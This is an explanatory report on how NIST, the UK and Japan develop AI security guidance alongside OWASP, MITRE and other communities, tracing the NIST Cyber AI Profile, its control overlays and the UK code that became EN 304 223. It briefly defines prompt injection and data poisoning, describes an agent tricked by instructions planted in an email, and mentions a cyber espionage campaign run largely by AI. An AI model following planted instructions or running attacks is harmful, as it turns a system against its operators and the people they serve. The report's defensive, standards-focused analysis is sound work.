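# How NIST, the UK and Japan coordinate AI security guidance with volunteer communities

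## Who writes AI security guidance and what force it has

AI security is the part of cybersecurity that protects AI models and systems, and the data behind them, from attack and misuse. Guidance on it comes from government agencies, formal standards organisations such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), and open communities such as OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project). OWASP's volunteers have written free advice on securing software since 2001. These bodies often draw on the same experts, and sometimes on the same text. Hardly any of their guidance is law, and a newcomer comparing two documents may find it hard to tell which has more authority.

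### AI security and AI safety

Four attacks recur in the guidance. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes a language model depart from its operator's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email. Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Model theft is copying a model without permission, either by taking its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or by querying it often enough to build an imitation. A supply-chain compromise reaches a system through a component its developer got from an outside source, such as a downloaded model, dataset or software library.

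AI safety is the broader concern with harm that AI systems cause, whether or not anyone has attacked them. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user is a safety problem, while one that leaks customer records because a stranger planted instructions in an email is a security problem. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter*, the founding document of an open online guide to AI security, defines its subject as threats to AI systems, as distinct from threats by AI. The charter also acknowledges that the two overlap. An attack that changes how a system behaves can make that system a threat to other people.

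A government institute's name is a poor guide to whether it works on threats to AI or threats by AI. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on security risks, including risks to national security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute still says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which are largely threats by AI in the Exchange's terms. The US government also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute kept the word, and it has a security team.

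### The government bodies

In the United States, most of the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) explains that the agency's AI work follows mandates from Congress, presidential executive orders and the needs expressed by industry and researchers. Its agenda can therefore change with the White House. Most recently, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new terms cover the same systems as the old ones, not a more advanced class. Documents issued before the order keep their original wording.

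NIST has two relevant centres. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works with companies on practical examples of how to apply cybersecurity standards. The second centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now uses that longer name. The centre's first tasks there match, almost word for word, those that the Department of Commerce set for CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI helps to develop security guidelines and voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, and evaluates models for capabilities relevant to national security, such as cyberattack or chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work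 with NIST staff for US "dominance" of international standards. CAISSI is therefore both a technical partner and a competitor to the foreign agencies that coordinate with it.

The United Kingdom's main document is a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) produced it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, and Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. The government's page on the former *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists three successors: the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the Department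 for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the Cabinet Office, which took over the AI Security Institute. The page does not assign the code to any of them. In September, Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers had admitted parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new department.

Japan divides the work among more bodies and coordinates them more formally. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) jointly write and update the AI Guidelines for Business. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024 to examine methods for evaluating AI safety, according to METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). It is based at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA, also called the "Innovation Platform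 Agency" in J-AISI's recent slides), a public agency under METI and the Digital Agency. According to J-AISI (2026), twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations, including IPA, take part in the institute. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses projects. J-AISI also publishes its own practical guides, including one on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it).

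### The standards bodies

ISO is a non-governmental federation, founded in 1947 and based in Geneva, with one national standards body from each of more than 160 countries. Only full members vote on its standards. Correspondent members observe, and subscriber members follow the work. The full members for the three countries are the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee (JISC), rather than any of the agencies discussed here. ISO tells its members that many national bodies are part of government or hold a mandate from it, while others are private organisations. ANSI, BSI and JISC differ considerably in how close they are to the state.

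For each ISO committee in which the United States takes part, a Technical Advisory Group of American experts agrees on a position by consensus, and ANSI, a private body, passes it on as the US position, according to ANSI's *U.S. Representation in ISO*. NIST staff who want to change an ISO draft on AI security would normally have to persuade such a group first. Puskar and Choi note in *A Review of U.S.A. Participation in the ISO and IEC* that the Department of Commerce still monitors how US interests are represented before international standards organisations, under the Trade Agreements Act of 1979.

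BSI is the UK's national standards body under a memorandum of understanding with the government, not a statute. The two sides updated the memorandum in October 2024, for the first time since 2002 (BSI, 2024). JISC is much closer to the state. A 1949 law created it to advise ministers, and its ISO entry gives the address of a unit inside METI, the ministry that co-writes the AI Guidelines for Business. Even so, a learned society, the Information Processing Society of Japan, does much of the detailed work on information technology. Its standards commission, IPSJ/ITSCJ, takes part in the relevant international committee and runs several of the committee's secretariats on JISC's behalf.

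That committee is JTC 1, which ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. JTC 1 documents, such as ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems, carry the prefix "ISO/IEC".

Europe has three recognised standards organisations. The members of CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) are national bodies, as in ISO and IEC. BSI (2024) counts 34 member countries, including the United Kingdom, which has remained a member since leaving the EU. The third organisation, ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute), also admits companies, universities and public authorities directly. A ministry can therefore bring a text to ETSI without going through its national standards body, as DSIT did with the code of practice that became the European standard EN 304 223.

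### Communities and industry groups

OWASP is the clearest case of a volunteer community. Its AI work includes the AI Exchange and the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks for software built on large language models. Contributors to the Exchange work publicly on GitHub and have waived copyright, so anyone, including a committee or ministry, may reuse the text without attribution. Many of the volunteers have day jobs in the industry. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the Top 10, was a security architect at the software company Kainos when DSIT hired him to write the guide that accompanies its code of practice.

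MITRE is a non-profit company that runs research centres funded by the US government, so the label "volunteer community" fits it badly. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In 2014 NIST chose MITRE to operate the research centre that supports the NCCoE, so one of the leading outside contributors to AI security guidance has also been a NIST contractor. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which started in July 2024 as a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, gets money and staff from its sponsor companies. Its founding sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that has corporate members but relies on volunteers for its working groups.

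The output of all four lacks a government mandate. "Community-led guidance" is the safer term for it because it covers texts by member organisations as well as individuals.

### From law to community guidance

The documents fall into a rough order of formal force.

| Kind of document | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | EU AI Act |
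| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI; the EU then cites it in its Official Journal | Nobody directly, but following it creates a legal presumption of meeting the matching part of a law | A European standard cited in support of the AI Act |
| Other formal standard | A recognised standards organisation, under its voting rules | Those who claim to conform to it | EN 304 223 |
| Government guideline | A ministry or agency | Usually nobody outside government | AI Guidelines for Business |
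| Community guidance | Volunteers or member organisations | Nobody | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |

This ranking can mislead. A buyer may write any of these documents into a contract, and the seller then has to comply with it even though no legislature has passed it. A guideline can also bind only some organisations. US federal agencies have to apply controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, to their own systems, while a private company may ignore it. The ranking also doesn't measure influence, since a ten-item list that developers read may well change more software than a formal standard behind a paywall.

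The force of a provision within a document depends on its verb. Under the drafting rules that ISO and IEC share, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a standard has the provision "Developers shall keep an inventory of their AI models," a developer without an inventory cannot claim to conform. If the verb were "should", that developer could still conform. Neither word creates a legal duty by itself. The UK code is voluntary, so its many "shall" provisions bind only those who have chosen to follow it. Comparing two documents on the same topic therefore means checking their verbs as well as their places in the table.

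### A proposed division of labour

A common account is that governments set the outcomes and volunteer communities list the threats and fixes. On this view, the two kinds of text complement each other because agencies have the authority to state what a secure system should achieve but move too slowly to track each new attack, while volunteers can keep up with new attacks but lack that authority.

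In the UK, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) sets out baseline principles. Respondents to a consultation in summer 2024 had asked for help applying them, so DSIT commissioned the implementation guide from Sotiropoulos. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. The OWASP AI Exchange describes its own role as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Its roadmap includes contributing its text to the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090.

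NIST's work fits the usual account much less well. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) project is producing overlays, each of which selects and adapts SP 800-53 controls for one kind of system. The planned series covers language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and limited human direction), groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST describes the overlays as focused on implementation, down to components such as training data and model weights. They also draw on NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to mitigate them, so a government agency is listing both threats and fixes. NIST takes comments through a Slack workspace that anyone interested can join, so outsiders can help shape the text while it is still a draft. If the usual account holds for the United States at all, community lists must supply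 something that NIST's taxonomy and overlays lack, such as earlier warning of new attacks or advice that developers find easier to use.

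## How NIST drafts its AI security guidance

NIST spreads its AI security guidance across several publications. One describes how to manage the risks of AI in general, and another catalogues attacks. The rest cover how to develop a model securely, which parts of a security programme to strengthen first, and which safeguards to apply to a particular kind of system. The last two are still drafts, and NIST has worked on them openly enough for outsiders to see what was contributed and by whom.

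### What each document is for

| Document | Job | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | A process for managing the risks of AI | Version 1.0, 2023; revision under way in December 2025 |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | A taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to mitigate them | Final, 2025 |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development practices for generative AI | Final, 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Priorities for an organisation's security programme | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
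| SP 800-53 control overlays | Safeguards for one kind of AI system | Annotated outline, January 2026 |

The AI RMF is the broadest of these and has the least to do with security. It is meant to help organisations build trustworthiness into how they design, develop, use and evaluate AI, and it groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers security alongside other concerns such as fairness and privacy. For cybersecurity, it refers readers to older NIST documents that are not specific to AI, including the similarly named Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37). NIST says organisations can use the two frameworks together, because an AI system's security depends heavily on the computers and networks it runs on.

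AI 100-2 gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.031, so that other documents can refer to the attack without describing it again. It also records what makes attacks succeed. For example, extraction attacks, which get a model to reveal what it learned in training, work better when the attacker starts with specific information.

SP 800-218A is mainly for people who build models. It adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to generative AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page, it identifies the model components that matter most for security and gives good practices for protecting them.

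### The Cyber AI Profile

The Profile starts from the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations of any kind. The CSF has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which divide into 22 categories and then into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is an outcome that organisations can achieve by whatever method they choose. For example, ID.AM-01 is that an organisation maintains inventories of the hardware it manages.

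*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI affects each of the 106 outcomes in three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with their data and supply chains. Defend covers using AI for cybersecurity work, such as sifting through large numbers of alerts. Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails. Only Secure is AI security in the strict sense, so its column is the most relevant for comparing the draft with the UK code or OWASP's lists.

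Each of the 106 outcomes has a cell for each of three focus areas, making 318 cells in total. Each cell has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). A priority of 3 means that the outcome may be less urgent, not that an organisation can skip it. The cells also contain short advice and informative references, which are optional sources that a reader may find helpful. Where AI raises no special considerations, the advice is the stock phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

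Under subcategory PR.AA-05, for example, an organisation sets, enforces and reviews access permissions in line with two old security principles. Least privilege means that nobody gets more access than their role requires, and separation of duties means that no single person controls a whole sensitive process. Suppose a shop has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and looks up their orders. Under least privilege, the agent can read the order database but cannot issue refunds. An attacker who plants instructions in an email may still fool the agent but cannot make it pay out money.

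For all three focus areas, the draft advises giving AI systems their own permissions, separate from those of other users and machines on the network, and applying least privilege to agents. It then lists twelve relevant SP 800-53 controls. Under Secure and Defend, it also cites a wider set of sources, including a security framework from the software company Databricks and the annual threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

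| Focus area | Priority | Advice for PR.AA-05 | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need new access policies, because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways | OWASP AI Exchange and Top 10, MITRE ATLAS, ENISA, Databricks, AI 100-2, two research papers |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins; organisations should review the privileges of their defensive agents periodically | OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS, ENISA, Databricks, AI 100-2, one research paper |
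| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but access policies need to be robust because attackers can use AI to obtain credentials, for example by brute force at scale | AI 100-2, one research paper |

A security manager could use this row to argue for time and money, but it would not help much with configuring the agent's account.

Across the draft, AI changes less than one might expect. In the Secure column, the stock phrase about standard practices appears for just over half of the 106 outcomes. Megas and colleagues give high priority to 23 outcomes under Secure, 28 under Defend and 24 under Thwart. Only six outcomes are high priority in all three: finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, training staff, keeping logs, and establishing the root cause of an incident. Most of these were already standard in cybersecurity before language models.

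The priorities are expert judgements. Megas and colleagues call setting them "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, subject expertise or both, and they expect organisations to adjust the numbers to their own circumstances. Many cells include a short rationale, but there is no scoring method for checking why least privilege is a 1 under Secure and a 2 under Defend.

### From an outcome to a control

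The overlays give the detail that the Profile leaves out. NIST (2026) used AC-06 (Least Privilege), one of the twelve controls listed for PR.AA-05, as a worked example in its annotated outline of the first overlay. That overlay is for predictive AI, meaning systems that learn from past data to forecast or classify. It covers two business uses, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' CVs.

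NIST builds an overlay in three steps. Staff first map the attacks and mitigations in AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls. They then identify which of those controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has adopted NIST's "moderate" baseline, the standard set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, they tailor the selected controls to the use case.

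The entry for AC-06 opens with the control's existing place in the moderate baseline and its application throughout the life of a model. An organisation may manage access to its AI through its existing identity system. In its new advice, NIST says an organisation should work out the minimum access needed by each user, service, model and pipeline (the chain of automated steps that prepares data and trains the model). NIST suggests giving every training pipeline, monitoring agent and inference service (the part that runs the finished model) its own unique identity. Service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry ends with the identifiers of two attacks from AI 100-2 that the control helps to counter.

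An engineer could act on that, but NIST puts all of the new advice in the control's "Discussion", its explanatory text, and leaves the requirement itself unchanged. It does the same for all eleven sample controls in the outline. It fills in a parameter for only one of them, vulnerability scanning, recommending scans when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses according to risk.

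Six of the overlay's eleven sample controls are outside the moderate baseline, so even an organisation that had followed NIST's standard advice might have to add them. One of the six is a control against exfiltration, and NIST applies it to information about a model that could help someone plan a further attack. The outline lists 48 more controls and enhancements as candidates.

Starting from the moderate baseline makes sense for federal agencies, which have to apply SP 800-53 to their systems anyway. A small company that has never used the catalogue would need to implement much of the baseline before the overlay would be useful. NIST seems aware of the problem, since it has asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an organisation already has. Even when the overlays are final, NIST will not require organisations to use them.

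NIST plans an overview volume, IR 8605, and four further volumes that cover five use cases.

| Volume | Use case | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Systems that forecast or classify, such as those for credit underwriting |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Assistants built on large language models |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | SP 800-53 controls matched to the practices in SP 800-218A and a draft on misuse risk |
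| IR 8605D | Single agent | One AI system that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision |
| IR 8605D | Multi-agent | Several such systems that coordinate their actions |

This is also the planned order of release, which puts agents last.

### Whose work the draft Profile cites

Informative references are a rough measure of how much a NIST document draws on outside work. The counts below show how many of the 106 subcategories in the December 2025 draft cite each source.

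| Source | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Databricks AI Security Framework | 103 |
| ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 | 98 |
| OWASP (all projects) | 81 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 70 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | About 45 |
| J-AISI | 0 |
| UK government, ETSI or ISO | 0 |

The work of OWASP's volunteers therefore appears in far more places than NIST's own attack taxonomy does. On its face, this is strong evidence that NIST values community work.

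The individual citations are less impressive. The draft cites only one entry of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications by number, LLM03, on supply chains. LLM03 often appears alongside the AI Exchange's page on general governance and the ENISA report, and this same group of references is listed under outcomes with no obvious link to supply chains, such as estimating the magnitude of an incident. The draft discusses prompt injection several times but never cites the Top 10's entry on it by number. Much of this looks like a first pass meant to be refined later. The Thwart column has no OWASP citations, and about 40 of its 106 cells contain only a note that AI-specific references are "pending additional inputs".

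The advice on ID.RA-02, the outcome that an organisation receives threat intelligence, is a better sign of what NIST wants from the communities. There, Megas and colleagues recommend OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of AI failures) as sources on new threats. They add that new prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI journals than in the usual cybersecurity sources. NIST already has its own taxonomy, so the communities mainly contribute early warning here.

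The draft uses foreign governments' guidance unevenly. It cites ENISA almost throughout. It lists J-AISI's guide to known attacks on AI systems among the works that informed it, but no subcategory cites the guide. It doesn't mention the UK's code of practice, which was published eleven months earlier. ISO appears only in two footnotes, neither about how to secure an AI system. Megas and colleagues say their literature review is still in progress, so these gaps may close. For now, a British or Japanese organisation could not use the draft to see how its government's advice corresponds to NIST's.

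The most-cited outside source is a framework from Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software, rather than guidance from a community or government. The framework is a numbered list of controls, which makes it convenient to cite. That may explain its 103 citations better than any view about its quality.

MITRE helped write the draft and is also one of its sources. The cover carries NIST's name, but according to the publication record, only two of the nine named authors, Katerina Megas and Barbara Cuthill, work for NIST. The other seven are from MITRE, NIST's contractor at the NCCoE. MITRE's staff do not appear to have favoured their own catalogue, ATLAS, which comes behind three other outside sources in the counts. MITRE is more likely to have influenced the priorities, because those rest on expert judgement and most of the named experts are from MITRE.

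### How outsiders take part

NIST began the Profile with a concept paper in February 2025 and a public workshop in April. It then held three public working sessions in August and September, one for each focus area, and published the preliminary draft on 16 December. By then, according to NIST, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest. Anyone with relevant expertise can ask to join this group of professionals and advisers, so many members may not have helped shape the text.

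The public had 45 days to comment on the draft, until 30 January 2026. NIST provided a template for comments and warned that it might have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked reviewers whether to publish the three focus areas separately and whether a spreadsheet would be more useful than printed tables, among other questions. It also asked which guidelines, standards or mappings it should add as informative references, and why. OWASP, BSI or J-AISI could respond by proposing their own documents for the next version.

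Work on the overlays is more continuous. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and took comments on the January outline until 13 February 2026. Members of the project's Slack workspace can also talk to the staff in charge and contribute to the overlays, so a developer with an objection to AC-06 could raise it there without waiting for a formal comment period. Neither route gives outsiders a vote. NIST decides what to do with the comments it receives, whereas a national body in ISO can vote against a draft.

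The two projects came together at a workshop on 14 January 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, report several themes from participants in government, industry and academia:

- the difficulty of governing AI within organisations
- the stability of the Profile over time
- the ways in which attackers can reach AI systems
- a need for consistent AI terminology
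- more specific guidance based on risk, with aids such as use cases
- opportunities to use AI for defence

Some of these requests conflict. Adding use cases would probably make the Profile less stable, because specific guidance goes out of date sooner. The request for consistent terminology also conflicts with NIST's deliberate choice to leave "AI" undefined in the preliminary draft so that the document stays useful as the technology changes. The draft's glossary was still empty. NIST could meet the terminology request fairly easily by defining the main kinds of system and attack while leaving "AI" undefined.

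NIST held three more online sessions, on changes to the Profile's contents (28 April 2026), additions to its technical material (5 May) and ease of use (12 May). The topics are similar enough to the January themes to suggest that the comments had some effect, but how much won't be clear until the next draft.

### The delay

Neither the Profile nor the overlay series has reached its next stage, though only the overlays have missed a target date. When NIST released the preliminary Profile, it planned to publish an "initial public draft" in 2026. On 14 November 2026, nine and a half months after the comment period closed, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". (The page and the project were renamed when agencies switched from "AI" to "SI".)

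NIST has missed two targets for the overlays. It first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the overview and the predictive AI volume to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June 2026. On 2 December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still had only the outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

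NIST has good reasons to consult widely even if it takes time. It cannot make private companies follow its guidance, so it needs them to find the documents useful, and people who run AI systems are well placed to spot advice that would not work. Mistakes in a control are also expensive to undo once agencies have bought tools and written procedures around it. If the final version is slow to arrive, NIST allows federal agencies to use the ideas in its drafts in the meantime.

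But consultation accounts for only part of the wait. The comment period lasted 45 days, and the spring sessions were over in two weeks. By the November status, six months after the last session, NIST had still not posted a new draft on the page. It gives no reason there, but its caveat about resources suggests that staff time may be the real constraint. If so, cutting back on consultation would save little time.

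Waiting also has different consequences for the two. Most of the Profile's structure comes from the CSF, whose outcomes do not depend on any particular AI technology, and for about half of them the advice on securing AI is to continue existing practice. The material on threats does go out of date. The draft was current when it came out and cited Anthropic's report from that year on a cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. Such references need replacing a year later, and NIST could replace them without reopening the rest. It has already asked reviewers whether they would like the Profile in its online reference tool, which would make piecemeal updates easier.

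The delay to the overlays is harder to defend, because they are where NIST sets out what engineers should do, and a delay to one volume is likely to delay the later ones. Agents are covered last, although they can act on an attacker's instructions as well as repeat them. An agency that wants to secure an agent today can find the general principle in the Profile and the attacks in AI 100-2, but for the controls it would have to adapt an outline that NIST wrote for systems that predict equipment failures and screen CVs.

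## How a UK code of practice became a European standard

The UK government handed its AI security text to a standards organisation, whereas NIST keeps control of its documents from concept paper to final version. Between November 2023 and December 2025, guidelines from two cyber agencies became a voluntary code of practice and then a European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies across Europe have to adopt. Most of the substantive changes came from a public consultation in 2024, and the text hardly changed after that.

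| Date | Document | Who approved it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | Agencies from 18 countries | First version, in four phases |
| May 2024 | Draft Code of Practice | DSIT, for consultation | Twelve principles, with numbered provisions |
| January 2025 | Voluntary Code of Practice | UK government | A thirteenth principle, revised roles and an implementation guide |
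| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI technical committee | Links to the EU AI Act; less UK-specific text |
| May 2025 | TR 104 128 | ETSI technical committee | The implementation guide in ETSI's format |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | National standards bodies, by vote | Informative references only |

### The 2023 guidelines

The NCSC led work on the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and published them on 27 November 2023. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories from 18 countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. CISA (2023) counts 23 organisations, because some countries signed through more than one organisation.

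Japan signed the 2023 common text through its national cybersecurity centre, NISC, and a Cabinet Office secretariat for science and technology policy. METI and MIC, which write Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, did not sign, and J-AISI did not exist yet. CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI signed for the United States, but NIST did not. So most of the American and Japanese agencies that signed are not the ones that now write their countries' main guidance.

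The guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They suggest behaviours for each phase rather than setting requirements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) edition is mainly for providers of AI systems, including those that use another company's model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another).

DSIT's draft Code kept this sequence and some of the wording. The law firm Reed Smith lists the guidelines' first item as raising staff awareness of threats and risks, and DSIT used the same phrase to title its first principle. The draft added numbered provisions, verbs to show which of them were requirements, and a named group responsible for each principle, so someone could in theory check whether an organisation had complied.

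### What the consultation changed

DSIT asked for views on a plan for a voluntary Code, which ETSI would then use as the basis for a global standard. The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports the results.

| Question | Responses | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the two-part plan? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
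| Do you agree with the roles in the draft? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Does the draft give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Are any principles or provisions missing? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would the Code have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Support for individual principles ranged from 83% (supply chains) to 90% (staff awareness). Respondents chose to answer a survey of up to 50 questions, so their views are weak evidence of what industry as a whole thinks.

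Few of the responses came from continental Europe, although the text was on its way to becoming a European standard. Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 11% in Asia. Only 7%, or about five organisations, were elsewhere in Europe. Trade associations answered on behalf of many members, so the responses represented more organisations than these figures include.

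Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, and some respondents wanted the government to concentrate on work in other standards organisations or by the US and EU. The government replied that it would stay active elsewhere, but preferred ETSI for this project because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. These reasons do not explain why a new standard was needed.

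Other respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory immediately. The government declined, citing the 80% support for its own plan. Separately, it was planning binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

The most common complaint about the draft Code was that it lacked detail. The government claimed that "a majority" had found it detailed enough, but the figure was 45%. The government cited this support as one reason for not making the Code more prescriptive, and put the extra detail in an implementation guide instead.

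Most organisations expected the Code to have some effect on costs, but very few supplied figures. The government accepted that there would be costs and said it believed a successful attack would cost more. It gave no figures either, so the consultation did not establish whether a small company can afford to follow the Code. Some respondents also doubted that they could find people with the right skills. The government responded with a study of the UK market, which found a significant number of companies selling services that match parts of the Code.

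DSIT conceded several points. It rewrote the principle on human responsibility after complaints about the burden. It also cut back the provisions on security testing, partly because there was no internationally agreed framework for red teaming. The final Code requires testing before deployment but only recommends using independent testers. DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and replaced the term "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "Data Custodian". It rejected requests to cover ethics, bias and safety because the Code covers only security.

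Among other changes made after feedback, DSIT turned a recommendation to publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that let a recipient check that a model file is genuine) into a requirement. It also downgraded being able to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation.

In its response, the government wrongly reports that provision 3.4, on continuously monitoring system infrastructure, became a "shall" because of feedback. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published the same day, uses "should" in provision 3.4, and ETSI kept that verb. Either DSIT changed its mind late or someone made a mistake, but the Code is the text to follow.

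### What the standard requires

The Code and the standard have the same 13 principles and 72 provisions. The "72 trackable principles" that ETSI (2025) advertised in the earlier specification are the provisions. In the table below, a provision counts as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
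| Secure design | 1–4: awareness, design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

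The maintenance phase is the only one in which recommendations outnumber requirements. In this phase, under principle 12, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes the requirement "System Operators shall log system and user actions". The next provision, which begins "System Operators should analyse their logs", is only a recommendation. A company that logs everything but never looks at the logs can therefore conform if it meets the other requirements, even though it would probably miss an attack.

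Three groups have most of the responsibility. Developers create or adapt AI models or systems. System Operators deploy them within their own infrastructure or maintain them. Data Custodians control permission to use the data and are responsible for its integrity.

One organisation can have several roles. Suppose a shop builds a customer service chatbot on a model it accesses through a provider's API. The provider is a Developer. The shop is also a Developer because it adapts the model into a new system, and a System Operator because it runs the chatbot. If it controls the order records that the chatbot reads, it is a Data Custodian too. Small companies that buy in their AI may not expect so many of the provisions to apply to them.

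The standard also defines End-users and Affected Entities. These groups mostly receive information and support from the others, but End-users share the duty to protect sensitive data.

The provisions are broad, so engineers need other sources to learn which attacks to defend against. One provision requires Developers and System Operators to make sure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but doesn't specify how or how well. Another limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, which is the principle of least privilege that NIST applies in its draft Profile. No provision mentions prompt injection by name. Indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction, as an example of how AI differs from other software.

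### How ETSI approved it

ETSI first published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the Code. ETSI's *Standards making process* explains that a technical specification needs approval only from the committee responsible for it, here the Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence. There was no national vote at this stage.

The committee made few changes and left the substance of the provisions alone. It renumbered them in the specification, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), so that provision 1.1 became 5.1.1-1. It removed the Code's references to Microsoft and Deloitte and its advice to consult the UK's data protection regulator. It also noted that Developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act and System Operators can be "deployers".

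Some of the Code's wording survived in the European standard by accident. The standard still gives expectations in "the voluntary Code" as the reason for having a group called End-users. It also defines Affected Entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems", which taken literally would include almost everyone. The drafters probably meant those affected indirectly, but the phrase appears in the Code, the specification and the standard.

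To become a European standard, the text needed a national vote. The procedure has four main steps:

1. ETSI sends the committee's draft to the national standards bodies.
2. Over 90 days, each body consults people in its own country, sends in any comments and casts a vote.
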